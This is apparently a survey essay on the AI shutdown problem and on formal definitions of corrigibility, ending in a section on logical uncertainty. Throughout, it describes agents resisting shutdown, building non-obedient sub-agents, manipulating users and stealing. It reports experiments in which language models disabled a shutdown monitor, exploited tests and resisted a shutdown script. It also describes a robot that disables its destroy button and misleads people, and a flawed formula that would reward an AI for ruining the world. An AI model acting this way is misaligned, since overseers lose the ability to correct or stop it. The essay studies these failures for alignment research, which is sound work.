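*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) represents the shutdown problem as a causal chain: the agent's first decision, the human's request, the agent's second decision, the shutdown itself, and the human's utility. The second decision and the shutdown are separate because an agent can decide to obey and still not shut down completely, for example if it has built sub-agents that keep running.

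Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or it could steer the conversation so that the user never asks. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human requested shutdown, the agent and its sub-agents would certainly shut down. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where S = 0 means shutdown and do(H = 0) means that the request is made, whatever would otherwise have led to it.
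- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the human's information, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, a neutral level.

Obedience is not enough because a chatbot that always stops when asked can still mislead people so that they never ask. Requiring vigilance rules this out, but the agent can still make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would cause a disaster and even a vigilant human would have no reason to do so. The caution requirement rules out this second case.

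Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does not make the human worse off than the neutral level of 0. When shutting down is better than continuing, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The expected utility is therefore at least what shutdown would give, and caution ensures that shutdown would give at least 0.

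Carey and Everitt compare this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the agent shut down whenever it should. One shutdown-aligned chatbot manipulates the user, works out what the user really values, and does the opposite of what the user says, but always shuts down at the right times. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour has a utility of −1, while shutdown would have given 0. Obedience and vigilance protect people who change their minds in this way, as long as the change does not make them less vigilant (Theorem 14).

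The framework also shows what earlier methods did and did not achieve. *Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, adds the normal utility the agent would get if someone intervened to prevent a button press to the shutdown utility it would get if someone intervened to cause one. In the 2015 example of the construction machines, obedient machines score 99 + 0 and disobedient ones score 100 − 1,000,000, so the agent builds obedient machines. The agent also gains nothing from an arm that presses the button after an unlucky coin toss, because the intervention sets the button regardless of the arm. Causal indifference therefore handles both 2015 counterexamples, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. To prove that it is shutdown instructable, Carey and Everitt have to assume that indifference leads to vigilance.

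Carey and Everitt's definition tolerates some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the overall result is good. The 2015 definition forbade attempts to manipulate the programmers, but Carey and Everitt argue that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test than one based on intentions, because nobody has to look inside the agent. Their definition also doesn't require the agent to be useful, since an agent that always shuts down satisfies it if shutting down is harmless, so they suggest maximising an ordinary objective subject to the definition's three conditions.

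A more serious difficulty is that vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an engineer who could specify that utility would have little need for a shutdown button. They see the definition as a target for methods that need less information, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or rewarding reversible actions. These methods may not meet the definition, because it requires vigilance with probability one.

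### Giving up complete preferences

Elliott Thornley looked for the difficulty in a different place, the standard assumptions about rational preference. In a theorem from 2024, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates, an agent can prevent a button press, leave the button alone, or press it. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
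2. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It likes higher chances of better outcomes.
4. It does not mind shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices.
6. It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, if everything else is the same.

Such an agent will reliably cause or prevent a press of the button, depending on whether it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed or unpressed.

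To leave the button alone, the agent must have no preference between its being pressed and not being pressed. With ordinary preferences, this is as hard to get exactly right as a fixed reward for shutting down, since one extra paperclip on either side would create a preference. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which small changes like this upset less easily. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single utility scale can represent this, because pistachio would have to equal two different numbers.

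Thornley proposes that an agent should have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until the agent is shut down. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

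This might suggest that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent treats every length as possible, so its actual options differ only in how likely each length is. The argument also assumes that the agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as someone with no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel will not bribe the shopkeeper to bias it. From this Thornley derives *Neutrality*: if X is at least as good as Y for every possible length, and better for some length, the agent chooses X.

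Suppose that an agent cares only about paperclips, and that resisting shutdown costs one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown, but an agent that is neutral about when it is shut down allows it, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown came early or late. The argument works even though the agent's goal is useless to people.

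Neutrality does not settle every choice, such as whether an agent should earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown is early and the second if it is late. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent satisfies *Neutrality+*, which means it adds up an option's utility for each possible length and ignores how likely the option makes each length. If a dollar counts equally at either length, the options score 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. Thornley's agent therefore acts as if it cannot affect when shutdown comes, whereas the 2015 agent acted as if nobody would ever press the button.

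This indifference can make the agent reckless. For example, an agent can earn $1 by working, with a 99% chance of staying on to earn another $100, or $2 by stealing, with only a 1% chance of staying on to earn the $100. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because stealing pays $1 more whether it is shut down early or stays on. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. Retraining would come too late for crimes that cause irreversible harm.

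Another case, which Thornley credits to Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt, changes the paperclip example. If the agent resists and survives, it takes this as evidence of its own power and expects to make 10 paperclips. Neutrality no longer applies, because allowing shutdown is better if it comes early and resisting is better if it comes late. With equal weight on each length, Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no resources into resisting and would rarely succeed. This reply is a judgement about which situations are likely, and no theorem supports it.

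Neutrality+ also has the fault that Soares and colleagues found with their example of a coin and a mechanical arm. Thornley's agent will make $2 whatever happens, and a coin toss at the start determines whether it could later make another $3. After a bad toss, it will stay on and earn nothing more. After a good toss, people will probably shut it down early. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists this shutdown, which raises the probability of staying on and earning the $3 from 10% to 40%. If it is shut down early, it earns $2 with or without the robot. But the robot raises its average earnings when it is shut down late from $2.50 to about $3.30, because more of the late shutdowns now follow a good toss. The agent therefore builds the robot, which violates the requirement not to prevent a press of the shutdown button. Thornley acknowledges this flaw but argues that it is unlikely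 to matter much in practice.

Sub-agents are less of a problem if the agent makes them by copying itself, since the copies will be neutral too. Thornley expects that making capable but non-neutral agents would require a training process that people could watch for. Meeting the requirement about sub-agents therefore depends on engineering and supervision.

### Separate objectives in strict priority

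*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these approaches. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human, and it attaches a shutdown instruction to every act. Under non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a detailed design based on similar priorities.

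Nayebi begins with an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of reward. In the class of environments it covers, an agent that shuts down receives 0 reward forever. A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum, and some states that people consider catastrophic give a positive reward. An agent in one of these states therefore receives more reward by staying on than by shutting down, and more still by tampering. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five 2015 criteria across this class. The result depends on these assumptions about the environments, particularly the positive reward for catastrophic states and the zero reward for shutdown.

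The replacement has five objectives, in descending order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi adds up the five scores with very unequal weights. If the task score lies between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions in the most favourable case. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score from −1 to 1, which adds 86 to the total. Telling the truth instead of lying adds 44, and the largest possible increases in the impact and task scores add 21 and 20. These three gains total 85, so even together they cannot make up for the 86 the agent loses by disobeying.

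The total is still one number. The design avoids the impossibility result by rewarding deference directly and making that reward larger than any reward from the task. In a single round of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the best policy meets every 2015 requirement except the one about sub-agents, which does not arise in a single round. The robot also waits when it and the human have different information. Garber and colleagues had shown that in such cases, giving the human more information can make an ordinary assisting robot less willing to wait.

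A drawback of Nayebi's approach is that the robot waits for permission whenever it can. Carey had considered a robot that defers to the human whenever it is indifferent, and objected that constant deference defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. The same objection applies to Nayebi's robot, although Nayebi considers it to meet the requirement to pursue the normal goal because it does the task as well as the higher priorities allow.

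Nayebi also proves that a policy can meet the corrigibility criteria and still leave people worse off on average, or help people while violating the criteria. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi brings back vigilance and caution as assumptions about the human and the situation. For agents that act over many rounds and create other agents, the guarantee becomes a limit on the probability of violating a requirement, and the limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five objectives. If attackers can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever violate a requirement, although checks over a limited number of steps remain possible.

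### Goals that accept updates

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) starts from any goal and changes how the agent evaluates its actions. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if it were guaranteed to keep that goal through every update people send through official channels. Such an agent gains nothing by blocking updates, including shutdown.

The transformation has three steps:

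1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, to accept or refuse updates.
2. Reward each action immediately with the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does refuse.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose an agent is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can go directly or first make a detour to a button that blocks such requests. If the direct route is worth 10 without a shutdown, a request is 50% likely, and the detour costs 1, a bonus of 0.1 gives these values:

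| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Because the agent can refuse without penalty, it gains nothing from the detour, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The agent therefore takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that this works for every "basic" goal, meaning one that the agent does not value keeping for its own sake, and that it does not reduce performance before an update request arrives.

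However, this works only if preventing updates has some downside for the agent. Carey had described a robot that could gain by reusing the parts of its shutdown button. If dismantling the button raised the value of the direct route to 11, Hudson's agent would dismantle it, since 11.1 is more than 10.1. It would do so even if updates could never change its goal, so Hudson's definition still classes it as corrigible. Thornley discusses a similar case, where an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Hudson and Thornley call such prevention accidental or unintended, and both leave people to guard against it, for instance by providing several ways to shut the agent down. Holtman's car factory example also depended on tampering having a significant downside for the agent.

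Hudson extends the transformation to sub-agents by adding a penalty for creating agents that are not corrigible. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to write code that could pass its tests only by exploiting them, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to do this. When told only to pass the tests, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time if they knew they could. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time but still tried to exploit the tests 92% of the time. Nayebi's independence result allows for this combination of accepting shutdown and behaving badly. The experiment does not show whether training would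 instil the transformed goal, since the models only received a description of it.

Hudson criticises Thornley's agents for losing performance and for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Designers can reduce the weight that a Neutrality+ agent puts on a particular trajectory length, but the agent will not adjust that weight when its own actions change the odds of that length.

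### Whether the problem is as hard as the proofs suggest

Thorstad questions the need for such elaborate definitions, at least as a defence against catastrophe. A dog may prefer to eat something off the pavement but still drop it when told to. Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request could change the agent's beliefs by giving it evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Once asked to stop, an agent that cares about people's wishes would also see a difference between leaving the shutdown button alone and tampering with it, so the theorem's sixth assumption would fail.

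Thornley had argued that it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that an imperfectly trained agent need not be so indifferent to people that it ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe. This shifts the burden of proof for the claim that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe by resisting shutdown. The reply is less useful to an engineer who wants a guarantee, because Carey's robot with the sign error receives the order to shut down, but the order gives it no information that could change its choice.

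Thorstad makes a similar objection to *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). The paper takes a reward function that makes shutting down best in a new situation, and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is no longer best. Each additional state like this gives another reward function that favours staying on. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, the agent will probably resist shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake.

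The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models working on mathematics problems learned that a script would soon shut them down. The three most capable, all from 2025, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. None of the tasks involved serious harm, so the results provide little evidence about the cases that concern Thorstad.

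His other objection is about how much value an agent might give up. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents on Thornley's plan by reducing their reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. In small grid worlds where agents collect coins, the trained agents got nearly ideal scores for neutrality and for usefulness, which is the number of coins collected divided by the most the agent could have collected in a life of that length. An agent that lives for two steps and takes one coin can therefore score as well as one that presses a button to delay shutdown and takes two. Adding more coins that only a longer life can reach makes the gap between their totals arbitrarily large.

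Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes on the grounds that one would be better off with the money whether or not one goes to jail. Thornley had anticipated the comparison. The argument fails for a taxpayer because the taxpayer prefers to stay out of jail, whereas the POST-agent has no preference about when it shuts down. That defends the agent's consistency, but the user may still care a great deal about the lost coins. However, the higher-scoring agent in the grid world gets its coins by delaying its own shutdown, which is the behaviour the training is meant to remove. How much of the loss counts against POST depends on whether the delay would have been harmless.

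Thorstad's own version of the problem is narrower. It requires agents to accept shutdown where continuing would lead to catastrophe and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Agents may encourage a shutdown request under this version, since an agent about to cause a disaster ought to. The table compares these definitions with the five requirements of 2015.

| Definition | Shut down when asked | Do not prevent a press | Do not cause a press | Build only obedient sub-agents | Otherwise pursue the normal goal |
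|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Weakened: needs well-founded uncertainty and a competent human | Weakened in the same way | Kept if the human chooses well | Dropped | Weakened: the goal becomes the human's uncertain utility |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Kept | Weakened: allows manipulation that does not avoid a needed shutdown | Dropped | Kept | Dropped from the definition, restored as a separate objective |
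| POST and Neutrality+ (Thornley) | Weakened: resistance must be costly | Weakened: fails in the coin case | Weakened: seeking shutdown must be costly | Weakened: relies on copying and supervision | Weakened: ignores effects on the time of shutdown |
| Five ranked objectives (Nayebi) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Weakened: limits the probability of failure | Weakened: waits for permission |
| Corrigibility transformation (Hudson) | Kept | Weakened: prevention must be costly | Kept | Weakened: needs a list of forbidden actions | Kept for basic goals |
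| Catastrophic shutdown problem (Thorstad) | Weakened: only where continuing would be catastrophic | Weakened in the same way | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

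## A formula for corrigibility that its author withdrew

Most of these definitions combine deference to people with some other goal. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks this is the mistake, because any other goal gives the agent reasons to resist correction. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the first post in a series written independently of MIRI, proposes building agents whose only goal is corrigibility, an approach it calls "Corrigibility As Singular Target" (CAST).

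Harms calls the person or group that an agent serves its principal. For Harms, a corrigible agent works to give its principal the power to find and fix flaws in the agent and in the results of its actions. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) illustrates the idea with short stories. An agent told to throw away all the food in a pantry is not corrigible if it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank, because it is pursuing a goal other than its principal's control. A corrigible agent ordered to switch itself off does so without protest, although it knows that people may change or destroy it while it is off. Told to kill a burglar, it warns that killing is irreversible and suggests disabling him instead, but obeys if the principal insists. Harms accepts that such an agent would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

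Harms also thinks corrigibility is a single, fairly simple property, and compares the 2015 attempt to solve shutdown separately with growing an animal's organs one at a time and stitching them together. A single formula might measure a single property, and Harms proposed one for corrigibility in June 2024.

### Power as a difference between outcomes

The formula measures the principal's power, meaning how much better things go by some set of values when the principal acts on those values and not on others drawn at random:

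power(*x*) = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d*′)]

Here *x* is the situation, including how the AI would respond to anything the principal might do, and E is an average over the following random draws.

1. Draw two value systems, *v* and *v*′, from a fixed distribution Q that favours simple ones. Each gives every outcome a number.
2. Suppose that the principal really holds *v*′ but acts as someone with *v* would. Call the outcome *d*.
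3. Suppose that the principal holds *v*′ and also acts on *v*′. Call the outcome *d*′.
4. Score both outcomes by *v*, and subtract the score of *d*′ from the score of *d*.

Harms had the principal in step 2 act on values that he or she doesn't hold so that the AI would earn credit only for responding to what people do. In one of Harms's examples, a queen's servants read her body language and bring her favourite dish whatever she orders. The formula gives her a power of 0 because her orders make no difference to what she eats.

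The subtracted term is a baseline that makes a score of zero mean powerlessness. Suppose the queen rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, so her average meal is worth 44.5. If she ordered according to randomly drawn tastes, every dish would be equally likely and her average meal would be worth 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. Perfectly competent servants would raise it to about 57. The full formula also averages over her possible tastes. If an AI forced everyone to order pizza because pizza is easy to provide, the two averages would be equal and her power would be 0.

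Harms fixed Q in advance because otherwise the AI could raise the score by changing which values people are likely to have, for example by making them more random. To compute the final corrigibility score, Harms starts with the power the AI's policy gives the principal, subtracts the power the principal would have if the AI did nothing, and multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1. This number is lower the more the AI changes people's actual values. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy, since that might change someone's mind.

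In a single round of the shutdown problem, the measure seemed to work. An AI that knows its principal wants it to shut down still waits for the order, because shutting down early would leave it unable to respond to any other order. It also helps the principal give clear orders. With many rounds, an AI that cared equally about every moment might refuse to shut down to remain useful to the principal later. Harms suggested giving most of the weight to the present but left the details open.

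### Obedience only in imaginary cases

In November 2025, Harms described a much worse flaw in the formula. Suppose that the principal's actions reveal the values behind them, that the AI also knows which values the principal really holds, and that it can bring about any outcome. The AI can then obey if the revealed values differ from the real ones, and if they match, make the world as bad as possible according to as many value systems as possible.

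A made-up example, with numbers that are not Harms's, shows why this policy scores well. There are two equally likely value systems. Each rates its own favourite outcome 1, the other's favourite 0, and a ruined world −10. *v* and *v*′ are the same in half of the draws and differ in the other half.

| | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score of *d* if *v* and *v*′ are the same | 1 | −10 |
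| Score of *d* if they differ | 1 | 1 |
| Average score of *d* | 1 | −4.5 |
| Score of *d*′ if *v* and *v*′ are the same | 1 | −10 |
| Score of *d*′ if they differ | 0 | −10 |
| Average score of *d*′ (the baseline) | 0.5 | −10 |
| Power | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In the baseline, the principal always acts on their own values, so the ruinous AI always ruins the world there. Subtracting the baseline's −10 adds 10 to the AI's score. The ruin doesn't lower its overall score, because *d* is ruined only when *v* and *v*′ are the same, and then the scores of *d* and *d*′ are equal and cancel out. An AI that ruined the world in every case would score 0. The high score comes from obeying when the principal acts on values they don't hold.

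Real people mostly act on the values they do have, so a real AI with this policy would ruin the world. Harms expects it would first make itself incorrigible and take over the Earth. The factor that protects people's values doesn't prevent this in the single-round model, because the AI can leave those values alone and do the damage after people have acted.

Harms originally expected the formula to make the AI obedient despite the baseline. In the baseline the AI sees only *v*′, so it can't act against *v* specifically, and Harms thought any disobedience there would carry over to the positive term. But the AI can tell the two cases apart by comparing actions with values, and it doesn't need to know *v* if it can find an outcome that nearly everyone would hate.

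### Two patches

The obvious repair is to delete the baseline and maximise the average score of *d*. In the example, obedience then scores 1 and the ruinous policy scores −4.5. Harms objects that the AI would have a reason to serve typical values whenever the principal's wishes were unclear. If most value systems would want the AI to gather power on their behalf, it might gather power until someone gave it clearer orders.

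Deleting the baseline brings back an AI that can ignore its principal. Suppose that, in the same example, there is also a compromise that both value systems rate 0.9, and that the AI misreads 20% of orders. Without the baseline, obeying scores 0.8 and imposing the compromise scores 0.9, so the AI imposes it whatever anyone says. With the baseline, obeying scores 0.3 and imposing the compromise scores 0, so the AI obeys.

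The deletion also leaves only a small margin against ruin. With a hundred equally likely value systems, *v* and *v*′ are the same in only 1% of draws, so the case that matters most in practice has hardly any weight. The ruinous policy then scores 0.89 against 1 for obedience. A reviewer of the series suggested keeping the baseline but halving it, and expected this to prevent ruin. It does with two value systems, where obedience scores 0.75 and the ruinous policy 0.5, but not with a hundred, where obedience scores about 1 and the ruinous policy about 5.9.

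Harms's other patch draws a third value system for the baseline, so that the principal there acts on *v*′ but holds unrelated values. Actions and values then match no more often in the baseline than in the rest of the formula, and the ruinous policy loses its advantage, scoring 0.25 against 0.5 for obedience. Harms believed this would stop the AI from gaining anything by knowing people's real values. But the patch made the formula more complicated and kept the minus sign, and Harms didn't think the result captured what power means.

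The minus sign remains a problem even when the AI ignores people's real values. Suppose the AI can carry out each order spitefully, in a way that the person giving the order rates 0.9 and the other value system rates −10. The baseline is then the average of 0.9 and −10, which is −4.55, so spiteful obedience scores 0.9 − (−4.55) = 5.45, while plain obedience scores 0.5. Harms noticed a version of this problem in the original 2024 post, writing that the AI could raise the principal's power by making a world built for one set of values worse by the standards of others. Harms described this as somewhat worrying and left it for later thought.

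Harms discarded the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. Lakatos would call this surrender, though Harms gave up only the formula and not the idea behind it. Harms still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, because people might recover from a near miss. But the same post weakened that argument. Harms had hoped that an almost corrigible agent would help people make it more corrigible, so that small errors would shrink over time. Harms now accepts that an agent can behave almost corrigibly and still need a completely different design to become fully corrigible. Harms also accepts that, without a better theory of minds, developers may soon run out of visible faults to fix while serious ones remain.

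### How few people had checked

The flaw went unreported for 17 months. Harms found it while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. None of the researchers who had read the series seemed to have noticed it, and as far as Harms knew, nobody else at MIRI had checked the mathematics seriously.

Readers had paid more attention to other parts of the series. In the list of posts on *0. CAST*, the post containing the formula has 26 points from readers, the informal account of corrigibility has 76, and the post announcing the flaws has 109. Points measure approval more than scrutiny, but a reviewer on the same page admits paying little attention to the formalism and doubts that it matters for the way people currently build AI. There were also few specialists to check the formula. Harms said in an interview summarised by Wilbin that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility.

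In June 2025, five months before the flaw came out, Potham and Harms proposed training agents on a formal measure of corrigibility by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They cited the 2024 post as the source of the measure. That post had warned that it would be a grave mistake to make such formulas central to a training process, and had recommended learning from carefully chosen examples instead. The warning was sound but general, and gave readers no particular reason to suspect the baseline.

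One commenter suggested that researchers should publish more broken proposals as exercises, with the flaw hidden, because people get little practice at finding such flaws. This formula would make a good exercise, since a counterexample requires only two value systems and a little arithmetic.

### Power as the range of attainable goals

The nearest formal successor, Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), leaves out the subtracted baseline and defines a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) had already proposed a measure of this kind three months before Harms announced the flaw, so the approach isn't a response to it.

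A goal here is a set of states of the world that would satisfy someone. For each possible goal *g*, C(*g*) is the probability that the person attains it when trying to, reduced for any delay. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(*g*)²

Someone who can immediately attain any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If each attempt succeeded only half the time, each goal would count for (1/2)² = 1/4, and the eight would sum to 2, giving log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this sum from axioms, including that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing and that reliable options are worth more than unreliable ones. They argue that squaring is the natural choice. They describe their rule for delay as a pragmatic choice.

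The ruinous policy fails under this measure, because a robot that ruined the world whenever people pursued their goals would reduce their power. Every term in the sum assumes that the person is acting on the goal in question, the case that cancelled out of Harms's formula, and there is no minus sign to turn a disaster into a gain. However, C(*g*) is never below 0, so a disaster lowers the measure only by putting goals out of reach, and nothing in it corresponds to the −10 in the example.

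The robot maximises a combined measure for everyone over time that gives the most weight to the people with the least power. It also allows for human error. In one model, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does little harm, the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts.

The robot's response to shutdown is further from what Harms wanted. In another model, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use either button too often or to depend on it too much. It usually disables the destroy button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce what people can achieve. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve their goals. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot does these things only when doing so increases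 human power by their measure, so it isn't clear that such behavior is undesirable. This holds only if the measure is right, but people may want to destroy a robot because they have found a mistake in its measure. Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a later paper and call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

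## Logical uncertainty: from lists of requirements to one criterion

Most of these definitions of corrigibility rely on expected utility, so they need a probability for every outcome. Probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, but not uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference with the example of someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs but is unsure of its output. They may be unsure either because a coin toss they didn't see decided the input, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and they haven't done the calculation. With enough time, they could work out the digit just by thinking, but not how the coin landed.

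### Why probability theory rules out this kind of doubt

Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then φ follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A if A implies B. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be equally certain of φ. If φ is false, the same reasoner must give it probability 0. The laws never allow 10%, the sensible probability for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

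Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended these laws by arguing that a bookmaker can use a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, to make a guaranteed profit from anyone who breaks them. The bookmaker can do this to somebody who gives φ a probability of 10% by calculating the digit before offering a bet. To be safe from such bets, a reasoner would already have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

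The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker laws for limited reasoners, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another set in 1967. In such schemes, an implication constrains the probabilities only once the reasoner has proved it. This permits doubt about φ, but as Garrabrant and colleagues object, it doesn't determine what probability φ should have before the proof. For example, it allows both 10% and 99%.

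### Coherence after unlimited thought

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described the beliefs a reasoner should have after thinking forever. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

1. P(φ) = 1 for every provable sentence φ.
2. P(φ) = 0 for every disprovable sentence φ.
3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

A coherent assignment allows uncertainty only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Because reasoning time is finite, the practical aim is a program whose probabilities approach such an assignment over time.

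Gaifman also wanted the reasoner to generalise. As it checks more cases of a true sentence of the form "for every *x*, …", its confidence in the whole sentence should approach certainty. Hutter and colleagues also argued for this requirement, and their 2013 assignment is the one that Sawin and Demski proved no program can approximate.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give an argument that explains why the requirements conflict:

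1. If a finite calculation can confirm a sentence, the sentence is provable and has probability 1. If a calculation can refute it, it has probability 0.
2. A sentence of the form "for every *x*, …" has probability 0 if one of its cases fails. If all its cases hold, Gaifman's requirement gives it probability 1.
3. The same reasoning applies to longer sentences, such as "for every *x* there is a *y* such that …". By repeating it, one finds that every sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
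4. A program that approximated these probabilities would therefore provide a definition of arithmetical truth within arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no such definition exists.

Sawin and Demski reached their result at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, according to MIRI's *New report* (2014), and they needed weaker assumptions. Suppose that a program's probabilities converge, satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and approach 1 for every true sentence of the form "for every *x*, …". Then, according to the abstract MIRI published, the probabilities must also approach arbitrarily low values for some short true sentences of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that …". The statement that there are infinitely many primes has this form, because it means that for every number there is a larger prime. A reasoner that generalises in Gaifman's way will become nearly certain that some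 true statements of this form are false.

Demski had already proposed a different assignment in 2012, which a program can approximate. The procedure draws sentences at random, one at a time, and discards any that contradict those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is eventually kept. A later post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, describes a variant that draws random programs instead of random sentences.

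Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement because it demands very little at any finite time. Given a slow program that outputs either 0 or 1, a reasoner could be 100% certain that the output is 0 and also 100% certain that it is 1 until the program finishes, and still become coherent in the limit. An even cruder reasoner could give every sentence probability 0, search for proofs, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when it found one. It would eventually be right about every provable sentence, but it would never give a sentence a sensible probability before proving it.

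### Learning frequencies and respecting logic

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, asked for good probabilities after limited calculation. Their test uses a sequence of powers of 3. The first two are 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

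The first digits of the powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so a fraction log₁₀ 2 of them, about 30.1%, are 1s. The Benford test uses a much sparser sequence. If its first digits follow the same law, and no quick calculation can predict them better, a reasoner should give a probability of about 30.1% to the sentence "the first digit of the *n*th number is a 1". A program passes the test if its probabilities for these sentences approach log₁₀ 2 as *n* grows.

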